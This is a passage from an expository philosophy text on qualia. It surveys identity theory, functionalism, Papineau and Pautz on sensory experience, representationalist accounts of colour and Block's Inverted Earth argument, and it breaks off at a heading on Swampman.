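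Premise 1 is secure for physical events, but an opponent can doubt whether it applies to things that have no location. Perhaps a non-physical quale gets its time from its correlate and has no place at all. An example from Jaegwon Kim shows how this might work. Xanthippe became a widow at the moment her husband Socrates died, and every observer, however fast they are moving, will agree that the two events were simultaneous, yet she was not in his prison cell. Sinhababu could reply that becoming a widow is no real change in Xanthippe, whereas a quale is supposed to be a real occurrence. He argues that giving non-physical things their own way of having times complicates our theory of time without explaining anything new. He also argues that anything in time must be in spacetime and so have a place, but someone who believes in non-spatial qualia would reject this. So the case for premise 1, as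 applied to dualists' qualia, rests mainly on simplicity.

Premise 2 is trivial if the quale is the brain activity. Dualists need evidence for it, and Sinhababu offers two kinds. The first is that when he opens his eyes under a clear sky, he notices no delay before the experience of blue. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because introspection cannot detect very small intervals, as Sinhababu acknowledges. Light takes about three thousandths of a second to travel from Chicago to Washington. If Michelle's experience occurred in Washington slightly longer than that after its correlate in Chicago, no observer would see the order reversed, and the delay would be too short to notice.

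His argument depends mostly on his other evidence. In every causal process that scientists have observed, causes reach their later effects through intermediate steps. A song heard yesterday can lead someone to buy the album tomorrow only because it has left traces in her brain today. If brain activity produced a quale after a pause, with no intermediate steps, it would be unlike any other causal process we know. The observed cases all have physical effects, and Sinhababu describes their support for a claim about non-physical effects as modest, but there is no evidence against that claim.

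If Sinhababu is right that experiences are located in the brain, both physicalists and dualists benefit. Physicalists can answer philosophers who deny that qualia are brain states because brain states have locations and experiences do not. Dualists can say that this redness belongs to this woman and not to her neighbour because it occurs in her brain. But dualists can then no longer define the non-physical as whatever is outside space. Sinhababu, following William Lycan, suggests defining it as whatever has basic constituents not found in non-mental matter. The argument does not show what effects, if any, the redness has in the brain, and Sinhababu assumes that it has none if dualism is true.

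## Qualities as states of the brain

Identity theorists hold that the redness of the woman's experience is a state of her brain, as lightning is an electrical discharge. This lets them say what the redness does, which property dualists have trouble doing. On their view, the brain state helps to move her hand towards the tomato, so the redness does too. Her movement has one set of causes, which we can describe either as neurons firing or as the tomato looking red to her.

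Identity theorists can explain the hallucination much as property dualists do, by saying that the fever and the tomato put her visual system into the same state. But they need no psychophysical law to link that state to the redness, because they hold that the state is the redness.

### One event, two descriptions

Many philosophers in the 1950s thought that logic alone ruled out the theory that experiences are brain states. They pointed out that people described their aches for thousands of years without knowing that they had neurons, and that the sentence "He is in pain but nothing is happening in his brain" does not contradict itself. In 1956 Place replied in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* that such arguments confuse two uses of "is". A square is an equilateral rectangle by definition, but somebody has to look at a man's table to find out that it is an old packing case. The table is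 nothing but a packing case, even though "table" does not mean "packing case". Place thought that consciousness is a brain process in the same way.

Place also asked why scientists sometimes conclude that two sets of observations are of the same event. Correlation is not enough, since the tides vary with the phases of the moon but nobody thinks that the tides are the phases of the moon. Scientists identify lightning with a movement of electric charges because that movement explains why people see a flash. Place thinks neuroscientists could likewise establish that experiences are brain processes by using those processes to explain what people report about their experiences.

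This standard is too low. An epiphenomenalist agrees that brain processes explain everything the woman says about the tomato, and still believes that the redness is something extra. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, accepts that no experiment could decide between epiphenomenalism and the identity theory. He compares epiphenomenalism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist, who held that God created the earth around 4000 BC with fossils and eroded rocks already in place. Gosse's theory fits all the evidence, but it leaves countless facts about the fossils unexplained. Smart thinks dualists' psychophysical laws are just as arbitrary, and that simplicity therefore favours the identity theory.

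Smart had anticipated Chalmers's comparison of psychophysical laws with the laws of electric charge. He expected physicists to find new basic laws about simple things such as particles, but a law linking a feeling to an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike any basic law we know. Until someone finds a simple law of the kind Chalmers hopes for, Smart's objection has some force. Still, Smart called his own view "largely a confession of faith", and his appeal to simplicity counts for little if the Mary or zombie argument succeeds.

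Place and Smart thought that experiences are brain processes but could have been something else. Kripke later persuaded most philosophers that if lightning is an electrical discharge, it could not have been anything else. Identity theorists now generally think the same about redness, and many use phenomenal concepts to explain why zombies seem possible.

### Nothing in the head has to be red

On Place's view, the redness can be in the woman's brain without a surgeon finding a tomato-coloured patch there. He traces the expectation of such a patch to what he calls the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a screen inside them. When someone reports a green after-image, nothing in front of him or in his brain is green. Place thinks the man means that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks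 at a patch of green light. An experience of green need not be green, just as an experience of lifting a heavy suitcase need not be heavy.

Smart agrees. He identifies the experience of having an after-image with a brain process, and denies that the after-image is a further thing. So identity theorists need no red sense-datum to explain the woman's fever. They can apply the word "red" to tomatoes, as people ordinarily do. For Smart, a thing is red, roughly, if a person with normal sight could easily pick it out from a heap of lettuce leaves but not from a heap of geranium petals.

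Smart was least confident about his answer to an objection from the philosopher Max Black. Even if the woman's experience is a brain process, she seems to recognise it by some feature, its reddishness, and this feature does not seem to be a pattern of firing neurons. So the dualist can give up non-physical experiences and still keep non-physical properties. Smart answered that her report is much less specific than it seems. She is reporting only that something is going on in her like what goes on when she sees a ripe tomato in good light, which leaves open whether that something is physical. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when the doctor is there.

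Smart's answer works only if people can notice that two experiences are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that they can. His answer also leaves out some of what the woman knows. Mary, in her black-and-white room, knows that what goes on in people when they see one tomato is like what goes on when they see another, but she does not know what seeing red is like. An identity theorist does better to say that the reddishness is itself a neural property, which the woman knows about by having it.

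### Papineau: experience is all paint

David Papineau defended a view of this kind in his 2021 book *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Papineau (2023) takes sensory experiences to be intrinsic states of people, meaning states that have no essential connection with anything else. Block and Peacocke hold that an experience of colour has some intrinsic qualities, which Block calls "mental paint", and also relates the perceiver to something beyond the experience. Papineau drops the second element, saying "it's all paint".

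Papineau agrees that experiences represent things, but thinks they do so only as sentences do. The marks "Elvis once visited Paris" could have meant something else, or nothing. The woman's reddish state represents red things because red things in her surroundings usually cause it and it guides her behaviour towards them. If a brain just like hers formed by chance in empty space, its state would feel the same but represent nothing.

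On Papineau's view, the redness someone is aware of when she sees a tomato is a property of her that no tomato could have. He writes such properties with a star, as in "red\*", to distinguish them from the colours of objects. Alex Byrne objects that this leaves too few bearers for the qualities. Someone may see a yellow banana next to a yellow lemon, but only one person is there to have the property yellow\*. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, answers that the person has one complex property, which we could call yellow\*-banana\*-next\*-to\*-yellow\*-lemon\*. Whether she also has a simpler yellow\* property depends on whether the brain state contains a repeatable part for yellow, which Papineau thinks likely in this case.

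Papineau still has to explain why the redness seems to be out on the table. He starts from Katalin Farkas's observation that some elements of experience come in stable clusters that change in predictable ways. As the woman walks round the table, the red\* element and the elements that go with the tomato's shape stay together and do not move with her. Pains and after-images do not behave like this. Papineau calls the clusters "quasi-objects". Their stability makes them seem independent of her, so she is tempted to identify the quasi-object with the tomato. They cannot be the same thing, because the quasi-object exists in her experience both in the kitchen and in the fever, whereas the tomato exists only in the kitchen. People who confuse them come to think that the tomato's own colour is present in their experience.

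Papineau's theory accounts for hallucination and allows redness to have effects. But he does not commit himself to physicalism in the book, and he says that even experiences made of "some distinctive mind-stuff" would not involve the shapes of things. If his arguments succeed, they show that sensory qualities belong to the perceiver, but concluding that these qualities are physical also requires the case for physicalism.

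### Is "round" part of the experience?

Adam Pautz objects that Papineau's theory leaves out shape. In Pautz (2023), *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, the example is an experience of an orange moving slowly to the right. Pautz argues, in outline:

1. A correct definition of what it is to have this experience will include spatial words such as "round" and "moving to the right".
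2. On the physicalist version of Papineau's view, we can define the experience fully in terms of kinds of neurons and the times, directions and intensities at which they fire. "Round" and "moving to the right" do not appear in the definition.
3. So this view is false.

Pautz calls step 1 the spatial claim, and thinks it is as obvious as the claim that a definition of the Japanese flag will include the word "round". The spatial claim would be true even without anything round in the perceiver's mind if, for example, having the experience consisted in its seeming to someone that a round thing is moving to the right. A physicalist cannot answer the objection by calling some neural feature "quasi-roundness", because the spatial claim is about the roundness that oranges and tomatoes can have.

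Papineau rejects the spatial claim. He grants that this offends common sense, but argues that common sense about the layout of experience is unreliable. If the woman sees a box behind the tomato, it isn't obvious that the box part of her experience is further away from her than the tomato part. Nor is it obvious that the moon part of an experience is bigger when the moon is near the horizon, even though the moon looks bigger there than overhead. A coin held at arm's length that just covers the moon in one position also just covers it in the other, and the coin seems the same size both times.

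These examples show that parts of an experience do not have spatial properties in any simple way, but Papineau acknowledges that Pautz never claimed they do. Papineau then suggests that Pautz's account conflicts with common sense too, since it says the experience only represents roundness and does not contain it. But Pautz can still say that the experience is essentially an experience as of something round, which is the part of common sense he set out to keep.

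Papineau's more serious argument is about causes. Experiences are concrete events with causes and effects. Representing something as round, he argues, is a relation to an abstract property, roundness, which may have no instance nearby. No scientist has found a cause that consists in such a relation. Three explosions can cause three echoes, but the number three does not help to cause them. He concludes that experiences cannot consist in representing things.

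Pautz makes two replies. First, philosophers already allow that a fact can be a cause because it depends in the right way on physical facts, and representing roundness could depend on a neural state in that way. Second, "It seems to her that something is round" may be true even if there is no abstract entity, roundness, for her to be related to. Papineau answers that a relation to an abstract thing is the wrong kind of thing to be a cause, whatever it depends on, and that he cannot see what representation would be without such a relation. Papineau's evidence from the sciences is suggestive, but it comes from cases that do not involve experience, and whether experience is an exception is the point in dispute.

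Pautz and Papineau agree that the spatial claim conflicts with the strict identity theory. Pautz argues that a brain alone in empty space could have the orange experience even though it had no physical connection with round things. If so, the link between the experience and roundness is not a physical relation. Pautz therefore gives up the strict identity theory for a looser physicalism, on which brain states necessitate the link. Papineau calls such a link "a kind of magic" and rejects the spatial claim instead.

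Pautz thinks a plain fact about experience should outweigh a contested theory in metaphysics, so Papineau first needs a strong reason to believe that the spatial claim is false. Pautz also asks why the claim seems so compelling if it is false. One explanation he considers is that round things cause the experience and people mistake the cause for a part of it. He argues that this is not enough, because if differently shaped objects regularly caused different headaches, nobody would think those shapes were part of what the headaches are. Papineau can partly answer this with his quasi-objects, since headaches do not form stable clusters that stay put as a person moves. Quasi-objects help explain why the woman's experience seems to be of something independent of her, but not why it seems to be of something round, so Pautz's argument is stronger on this point.

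### Functionalism: what the state does

An octopus may be able to feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a human's. If pain is a type of neural firing that occurs only in human brains, an octopus cannot feel it. Cases like this led many philosophers to functionalism, which identifies a mental state with its causal role. On a functionalist theory, to have the redness quale is to be in a state that ripe tomatoes and similar things normally cause, and that makes a person judge things to be closer in colour to oranges than to limes and call them "red". A pattern of neural firing plays this role in humans, but something else might play it in an octopus or a machine.

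Functionalism brings back a version of the causal problem, because the neurons seem to cause behavior by themselves, leaving nothing for the functional role to cause. Stephen Yablo answers with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet patch. She pecks because the patch is red and also because it is scarlet, and these explanations do not compete, since being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Yablo proposes that having a certain neural state is likewise a specific way of being in pain.

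#### Swapped colours

The best-known objection to functionalism goes back to Locke. Suppose the woman's neighbour has had his colour experience systematically reversed since birth. Ripe tomatoes give him the quale that she gets from unripe ones, and vice versa. He learned to call ripe tomatoes "red", as she did, and he stops at the same traffic lights. If all his states have the same causes and effects as hers, functionalists must count their qualia as the same, but by hypothesis they are different.

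Some functionalists reply that the swap would show in behaviour, because colours are not arranged symmetrically. Yellow, for example, is light at its most vivid, while blue is dark. Someone with yellow and blue reversed would make odd judgements about which colours are lighter or which resemble each other. This is a good reason to doubt that any human being has a perfectly hidden inversion. But functionalism, as a theory of what qualia are, should hold for all possible creatures, so the objector needs only a possible creature with a simpler, symmetrical range of colours.

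Other functionalists deny that two such creatures could differ in their qualia, which is hard to accept unless one is already a functionalist. Sydney Shoemaker offered a compromise. On his view, a state's functional role determines that it has some felt quality and how that quality resembles others, while the physical state that fills the role determines which quality it is. This gives the identity theorist most of what she wants, since she can say that the neighbour's brain is in a different state when he sees a ripe tomato, and that this difference is the difference in qualia.

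#### Missing colours

Ned Block argued that a state could play the right functional role without having any felt quality. He imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and a few simple rules, so that each person does the job of one neuron, and connecting the system to an artificial body. For an hour the body behaves as a person would. Functionalists have to say that if the body's cameras point at a ripe tomato, the system has a reddish experience. Block finds this hard to believe. The system is not a zombie in the philosophers' sense, because it is physically quite unlike a human being. Even someone who thinks zombies are impossible can therefore take the case seriously.

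Functionalists answer that our sense of what could be conscious is a poor guide here. A brain is a mass of cells that individually feel nothing, and we would not guess that it was conscious by looking at it. Shoemaker added that if a state without any felt quality could do everything that pain does, it would also make its owner believe that she was in pain. Then nobody could tell from the inside that her own pains had a felt quality. Epiphenomenalists face the same problem with Mary, and it counts against the claim that qualia could be missing while everything else stayed the same.

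Chalmers, who is not a functionalist in this sense, gave a further argument that, as a matter of natural law, systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs, so her behaviour never changes. If the final silicon version has no reddish experience, her redness must either vanish with a single chip, which seems arbitrary, or fade while she sincerely insists that the tomato looks bright red. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that a thinking person could be so wrong about her own experience. His conclusion is weaker than functionalism, because a law can connect two different things. But it is awkward for identity theorists who think that experience requires neurons, since they have to say at which stage of the operation the redness goes.

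### How many neurons make a quale?

The same difficulty arises inside an ordinary brain. Suppose the woman's redness is a process in which a thousand molecules of some kind take part. With no molecules, or one, there is no redness. With a thousand there is. It is hard to believe that the 569th molecule makes the difference, and neuroscientists do not define brain states so exactly. This suggests an argument against identity:

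1. In some cases, there is no definite answer to the question whether a brain is in the relevant state.
2. There is always a definite answer to the question whether a quale is present.
3. So the quale is not the brain state.

A transistor can hold an amount of charge that counts as neither 0 nor 1. Engineers can accept this as long as it happens rarely, because only the computer's behaviour matters. Experience seems different, because even when a person's brain is in a borderline condition, it seems that there either is or is not something reddish in her experience.

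A physicalist might reply that redness fades gradually, like a light on a dimmer. But even very faint redness is definitely present, so gradual fading never makes its presence indefinite. She can instead reject step 1 and identify the quale with a precisely defined physical state. She then has to accept a sharp cut-off at some number of molecules, with no explanation of why it falls there. A dualist whose law applies to all brains also needs a cut-off, but he can treat it as a basic feature of the law.

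Her best reply is to reject step 2. We find it hard to imagine a case where it is indefinite whether someone has an experience. But we imagine an experience by imagining having it, so we would expect this difficulty even if there were borderline cases. People waking from deep sleep or an anaesthetic may pass through such cases. So the argument from vagueness gives a reason to doubt the identity theory only to those who are already sure that consciousness is all or nothing.

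### Too many candidates

A related problem remains even if every physical state is perfectly precise. When the woman sees the tomato, a certain pattern of firing occurs in a group of neurons. Slightly different patterns occur too, such as one that leaves out a single neuron or one that covers a slightly longer time. All of them are present whenever she has the redness, so identity theorists have to say which one the redness is.

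In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) develops this into an argument against all attempts to reduce consciousness to something physical. He does not think brain states are good candidates, for the reasons about shape above, so his detailed examples concern tracking, the physical relation in which a brain state reliably indicates something in the surroundings. In one example, Mary lives on a planet where every black object has a red object hidden inside it. A fast chemical process links the two colours, so that if one changed, the other would too. When Mary looks at a black rock, her brain state therefore indicates both the black outside and the red inside, but she is aware only of the black.

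A reductionist might claim that awareness is some complicated relation, "tracking-17", that links Mary's brain to the black but not to the red. But there will also be a relation, "tracking-18", that links her to the red and differs only in reaching one step further along the chain of causes. If awareness is nothing more than tracking-17, Mary's relation to the red, which she is wholly unaware of, is almost the same as her relation to the black. Pautz finds this absurd, because being aware of a colour is utterly unlike being unaware of it. He compares it to telling a friend that you are in a state nearly identical to this morning's headache, but that it is not an experience at all.

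Awareness also gives people reasons for belief. Someone who sees black, grey and white can tell that black is more like grey than like white. If tracking-17 gives Mary such reasons, and tracking-18 is almost the same relation, it would be strange if tracking-18 gave her none. But if tracking-18 does give her reasons, she has reason to believe that red is more like orange than like green, although she has never been aware of any of these colours.

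The headache comparison applies to brain states too. If the redness is a pattern involving 10,000 particular neurons, then the pattern in 9,999 of them is physically almost the same, and either it is a second redness or it is not an experience. The identity theorist can answer that the word "redness" does not refer to exactly one pattern, just as "Mount Everest" does not refer to exactly one parcel of rock. Since all the patterns occur together, it is still true that the woman is having a reddish experience. This is a good account of what our words refer to, but it does not answer Pautz's main point, which is that a state with a feel should differ greatly from any state without one. An identity theorist has to deny this and say that the line between the two is not physically special. That position is consistent, but it is hard to believe about one's own headaches.

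### Looser physicalist views

Some philosophers want to treat redness as physical without claiming that neuroscience describes it completely. Sam Coleman suggests that a quale is a specific way of having a neural property, which reverses Yablo's view that a neural state is a specific way of having a mental property. On Coleman's proposal, a neuroscientist's description would leave out the quale, as calling a shape "triangular" leaves out that it is isosceles.

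This view offers a neat explanation of Mary's case. She cannot work out the redness from the neural property, even though the redness is the specific form that property takes, just as nobody can work out that a shape is isosceles from the fact that it is triangular. Nobody concludes from this that being isosceles is something non-physical added to the shape. The quale and the neural property also do not compete as causes, just as scarlet and red do not compete to explain Sophie's pecking.

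But two triangles can have sides of different lengths, and if the comparison holds, two people with the same neural property can also differ. One might have it in a reddish way and the other in a greenish way. Physical and neuroscientific descriptions would then not settle which quale a person has, so the proposal is not physicalist on the theory-based conception of the physical. Side length is a geometrical property, as triangularity is, whereas the felt quality seems to be a wholly new kind of fact about a firing pattern. Coleman has to explain why brains have this extra dimension. He could say that all matter has it, but that would bring him close to Russellian monism.

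Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, aims to avoid positing any extra properties. He holds that a complete physics would mention every property, but that some properties can be fully understood only by someone who has them. Mary, in her room, has a list of everything in the world. "Mary's list is inadequate because it is a list," he writes, so adding non-physical items would not help her. When she sees the tomato, she comes to understand an aspect of a property already on the list.

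Howell compares these aspects to the halves of an atom as the ancient atomists imagined it. We can think about the atom's front or back alone, but nothing could separate them, and someone who has listed the atom need not list its halves as well. The felt aspect of a brain state is likewise inseparable from the state. Without it, the state and its effects would be missing too, so redness makes a causal difference. Howell thinks dualists mistakenly infer two properties from our two ways of thinking about one. Black's objection to Smart relies on the same inference.

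A dualist will ask whether aspects are real features of brain states. If they are, they look like properties under another name, and Howell has to explain why physical descriptions omit them. If they are only ways of grasping a state, his theory comes close to the phenomenal concepts reply, from which he wants to distinguish it. Howell's own view is in between. He holds that aspects belong to the nature of the property, but that what makes each one the aspect it is depends partly on how a mind grasps it. His comparison with atoms helps to show how an aspect could be inseparable, but it is less helpful in showing how one could be hidden from physics, because anyone who knows an atom's size and shape knows that it has a front half.

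John Heil holds a more general view, on which every property is both a quality and a power. A ball's roundness is a quality, and it is also the ball's power to roll. These are one thing that we can think of in two ways, not two parts of the roundness. If redness is like this, the felt quality of the woman's experience is the same thing as some neural power, such as the power to make her reach for the tomato. The quality has effects because it is a power, and Mary failed to learn about it in her room because scientists describe properties only by their powers. On this view, Mary's case needs no special explanation, since describing anything only by its powers leaves out its qualities.

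With roundness, though, we can see why the quality and the power go together, since the ball's shape explains how it rolls. Nothing about the look of red seems to explain why neurons fire as they do, or why this power is redness and another is the taste of liquorice. Heil can reply that an identity needs no explanation, but he still has to say why only some qualities are felt. If every physical property is a quality, then the woman's liver and the table have qualities too, and something must distinguish her redness, which she is aware of, from qualities that nobody is aware of.

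## Qualities as physical properties of the things perceived

Representationalists can tell Heil that the woman is aware of the qualities her brain represents. They hold that her experience represents the tomato's skin as red, and that the redness belongs to the skin, if it belongs to anything, rather than to her brain.

Many representationalists also hold that red is a way of reflecting light and that awareness of it is a form of tracking, so that both are physical.

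### Trying to attend to an experience

The usual argument that redness is a property of the tomato starts from an exercise in introspection. *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (Harman 1990) describes Eloise, who is looking at a tree. She experiences the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her experience. Harman invites readers to look at a tree and try to attend to their experience of it. He predicts that they will find only more features of the tree, including how it looks from where they are. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, and Moore described something similar when he said that awareness of blue seems "diaphanous".

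Tye, in *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, turns the exercise into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If the woman were aware of her experience or any feature of it, she could attend to it on the basis of that awareness.
2. She cannot do this. When she tries, she attends to the colour and shape of the tomato.
3. So she is not aware of her experience or of any feature of it.
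4. So the redness she is aware of is not a feature of her experience.

Tye supports step 1 with the case of a perfectly camouflaged moth. Someone who looks at the tree trunk is not even in a position to ask "What's that?" about the moth, so she is not aware of it. Tye thinks that she is likewise not aware of her own experiences, but that she can be aware that she is having an experience of red, just as she can be aware that the muffins are cooked by hearing the oven timer, without seeing them. He concludes that the redness is a quality her experience represents, and that such qualities make up what the experience is like.

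Ned Block (2010) rejects this conclusion in *Attention and Mental Paint*, arguing that what it is like to see a red, round thing involves more than being aware of its redness and roundness or representing them. As Tye reports, Block thinks looking at a blue wall is easy, but whether we are then aware of intrinsic features of our experience is a theoretical question that introspection alone cannot settle. Tye replies, "It seems pretty easy to me."

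Block's point needs a fuller answer. If the reddishness is a neural property, as identity theorists hold, the woman is aware of that property whenever she notices what her experience is like, even though it does not seem to her to be a feature of herself.

Block also distinguishes awareness from attention. A person deep in conversation may raise her voice over a jackhammer and realise only later that she had been hearing it all along. Perhaps we are likewise aware of our experiences without attending to them. Tye accepts the distinction but says that we can switch our attention to the jackhammer and not to an experience. Loar disagrees in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*. He grants that experience is normally transparent but claims that another way of attending to it reveals its subjective feel. Careful people thus report different results from the same exercise, which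 supports Block's view that introspection does not settle the matter.

In a further argument, Tye agrees with his critic Martine Nida-Rümelin that when we attend to the colour the sky seems to have, we attend in the same act to what our experience is like. If there were two qualities, one in the sky and one in the experience, we should be able to narrow our attention to either. We can't, so Tye thinks there is only one quality, the colour. The weak step is the claim that we could always narrow our attention. When we see a tomato and a bowl, we can attend to the tomato alone, but it is less clear that we could separate two qualities if we were aware of one only through the other.

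According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), transparency makes it very plausible that visual experience represents external things and their apparent properties, but does not by itself show that experience has no other troublesome features. That seems right. Papineau can also explain why redness seems to be outside the perceiver, since on his theory people confuse stable clusters in experience with objects. Transparency also does not show that the red is physical, even if it shows that the red is on the tomato.

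### Red as a way of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, argue that colour is a physical property of surfaces. This property must help to cause our experiences of colour, and the eye must be able to detect it. It must also stay the same when the light changes, because a tomato does not seem to change colour when carried from a sunny garden into a kitchen lit by a bulb.

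The physical property that best fits color is reflectance, the proportion of incoming light that a surface would reflect at each wavelength. A ripe tomato reflects much of the long-wavelength light that reaches it and little of the rest. It would do so whenever light fell on it, so it is still red in the dark.

Some philosophers identify the redness instead with the tomato's power to look red to people. Byrne and Hilbert reply that square things also have the power to look square, and nobody concludes that being square consists in looking square. Others believe that the redness is on the tomato but is not physical. Byrne and Hilbert see no reason to add such a property if a physical one is available. They admit that many colour scientists hold that colour exists only in the mind or brain, but they suspect that these scientists confuse properties of an experience with properties that the experience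 represents.

Traffic lights and glasses of beer are also coloured, but their colours have little to do with the light they reflect. So Byrne and Hilbert widen the definition to cover all the light that leaves an object, whether the object reflects it, emits it or lets it through. Suppose a red lamp emits 50 units of light at some wavelength and reflects half of whatever falls on it. If 100 units fall on it, 100 leave it, so the ratio of light leaving to light arriving is 1. If 50 units fall on it, 75 leave it, and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio depends on the lighting chosen for the comparison, but the lamp has a ratio for each possible lighting, whatever light is actually falling on it.

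### What it takes to represent red

The word "red" stands for a colour because English speakers use it that way. No such convention gives brain states their meaning, so physicalists need another account of how a brain state can represent red. Most appeal to tracking. In the Tye essay, the model is a car's speedometer. When the car is working as designed, the needle points to 60 if and only if the car is going 60 miles per hour, and it does so because of the car's speed. That is why 60 on the dial means 60 miles per hour, even when a mechanic has disconnected the wheels and is moving the needle himself.

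A brain state can work like the needle. There are two main accounts of what makes red the colour that a particular state tracks:

- On the causal account, it is the colour that normally causes the state in the surroundings where the person lives.
- On the evolutionary account, which Fred Dretske defended, it is the colour that the state indicates when the visual system is doing what natural selection shaped it to do.

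Either account needs the word "normally" or an equivalent. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, explains why a bare causal link is not enough. When someone sees an apple tree, her brain state is caused by both the tree and its images on her retinas, but she does not see those images. A bare link also leaves no room for mistakes, because a state would represent whatever caused it. The evolutionary account offers a way around both problems. Our ancestors' visual systems may have survived because they helped in finding ripe fruit, not because they recorded retinal images. If so, those systems are for finding fruit, and they can fail at it.

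Representing red is also not enough to have an experience of red, since someone can represent red by tapping out the word in Morse code. So representationalists add further conditions. Tye says the representation must be available to affect beliefs and desires directly, and must not depend on the person having a concept of what it represents. Lycan appeals to the representation's role in vision.

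The woman's fever puts her brain into the state that normally tracks red, so her experience still represents red and feels the same.

A philosopher can accept this account of colour but reject this account of awareness. Byrne and Hilbert, for example, find no existing physical account of representation convincing, although they note that many would suit their view of colour.

### The order of the colours

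To people with normal colour vision, violet looks more like red than like green, although violet light is closer in wavelength to green light. Violet light has a wavelength of about 430 nanometres, green light about 520 and red light about 650. Colours therefore do not resemble each other as their wavelengths do.

Surfaces raise the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representational theories, Pautz argues that blue looks more like purple than like green, although blue things reflect light more the way green things do. C. L. Hardin adds that a red can be neither yellowish nor bluish, but every orange is both reddish and yellowish. Nothing in a list of reflectances seems to correspond to this difference between pure and mixed hues.

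Single shades also do not correspond one-to-one with reflectances. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor, called cones, and each registers only its total stimulation. Suppose a cone is twice as sensitive at 550 nanometres as at 600. Then 10 units of light at 550 and 20 units at 600 affect it equally. The eye judges the colour of a spot from just three such totals, and many different mixtures of light produce the same three. So two surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly alike in the same light, and there is no reason to pick one of these reflectances as the colour.

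Byrne and Hilbert answer this last objection by identifying a colour with a type of reflectance, so that all matching surfaces belong to one type. They needed types anyway, because two purple things usually reflect light differently. They admit that a physicist would find these types a jumble. But a surface belongs to its type whether or not anyone is looking, and rubies would have been red even if humans had never evolved.

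Their answer to the problem of resemblance is that colour experience is more complicated than it seems. When people judge how much red and yellow there is in a sample, they give similar answers. So Byrne and Hilbert propose that experience represents a surface as having certain proportions of four quantities, which they call R, Y, G and B. They give these examples:

| What the person sees | R | Y | B |
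|---|---|---|---|
| A ripe tomato | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Something orange | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Something purple | 55% | 0% | 45% |

A simple way to compare two colours is to add up the amounts of each quantity they share. The tomato shares 60 points of R and 20 of Y with the orange thing, for a total of 80. It shares 55 with the purple thing and nothing with a pure green. So it should look most like the orange thing and least like the green one, and it does. Violet light resembles red light on this proposal because it has some R as well as a lot of B. Pure hues are those with only one of the four quantities. Orange cannot be pure, because to be orange is to have both R and Y.

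Physicalists also have to say what R is. Byrne and Hilbert note that their proposal fits a standard theory of colour vision, on which the visual system compares the responses of different cones. In a simplified version, a surface looks reddish if the light from it stimulates the long-wavelength cones more than the medium-wavelength ones. R could then be a surface's tendency to reflect such light. Surfaces really have this tendency, but it is of interest only because of how human eyes are built. Critics can fairly say that the order of the colours comes from our visual systems, and that physicalists describe it as if it belonged to the tomato.

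Other physicalists respond that experience may be wrong about resemblance, so that violet and red look more alike than they are. This is consistent, but hard to reconcile with the tracking view. If brain states represent what they normally indicate, it is puzzling how they came to represent resemblances that were never there. Mohan Matthen suggests conceding that physicalists cannot account for these resemblances, but denying that this refutes their theory. Jackson would find this concession difficult because he holds that colours are positions in a space of similarities, so a theory that gets the similarities wrong would also get the colours wrong.

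### A trip to Inverted Earth

If what an experience is like depends on what it tracks, then a change in a person's surroundings could change what their experience is like. Block argued against this using an imaginary planet, Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart here, so ripe tomatoes are green and the sky is yellow. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English, but they use "red" for green things and "blue" for yellow ones.

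One night, scientists drug the woman, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, dye her skin so that she will not get a shock, and leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her double. She wakes and goes to the kitchen. The tomato on the table is green, but the lenses reverse this, and her brain goes into the same state as it did at home. She notices nothing odd. She lives there for many years. Block's argument then goes roughly like this:

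1. After enough time, green things are what normally cause the state that she is in when she sees a ripe tomato.
2. So on the causal account, that state now represents green.
3. What it is like for her to see a ripe tomato has not changed.
4. So what it is like is not fixed by what the state represents.

This argument does not undermine the evolutionary account, because the woman's ancestors evolved on Earth and her move does not change what their visual systems were for. Her state still represents red, so she has been misperceiving tomatoes ever since she arrived.

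Defenders of the causal account have to reject step 3 and say that ripe tomatoes gradually come to look green to her. Lycan and Tye have answered the obvious objection, that she would notice, by arguing that her memories would change too. When she says that tomatoes look as red as they did in her childhood, her word "red" now means green and her memory now represents green, so she is wrong about the past and cannot find out.

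Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, argues that this is not enough. If Lycan and Tye only point out that Block cannot take the traveller's memories for granted, they give no reason to think that her qualia change. If they claim that her memories do change in this way, they assume the theory in dispute. Bartlett notes that Harman invented the case in 1982, before Block took it up, to illustrate his view that a person who had adapted to Inverted Earth would see its sky as orange. So Bartlett thinks that the theory's supporters need to make this verdict plausible.

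Bartlett compares experience with thought, using Hilary Putnam's story of a planet that has XYZ where we have water. Many people readily agree that the inhabitants' thoughts about "water" are about a different substance from ours, even if nobody there could tell the difference. But few agree that someone's experience could turn from red to green while her brain stayed the same and she noticed nothing. Papineau also finds it odd that the same inner state should feel different because its distant causes differ.

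Tye gave up the causal account over a related difficulty. If the sky goes from looking blue to looking yellow, there should be a time in between, and it is hard to say how the sky looks then. It would be strange if it looked green for a while. Lycan replies that beliefs raise the same puzzle, since a belief about blue does not become a belief about yellow by being about green for a while. But a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another while its meaning shifts, and it is much harder to imagine an experience divided in this way.

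Another reply is that the meanings of the woman's words would change but her visual states would still represent what they always had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that few philosophers have pursued this reply. It would need an account of tracking on which many years of seeing green tomatoes do not change what her visual states represent, and the evolutionary account is the obvious candidate.

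### Swampman

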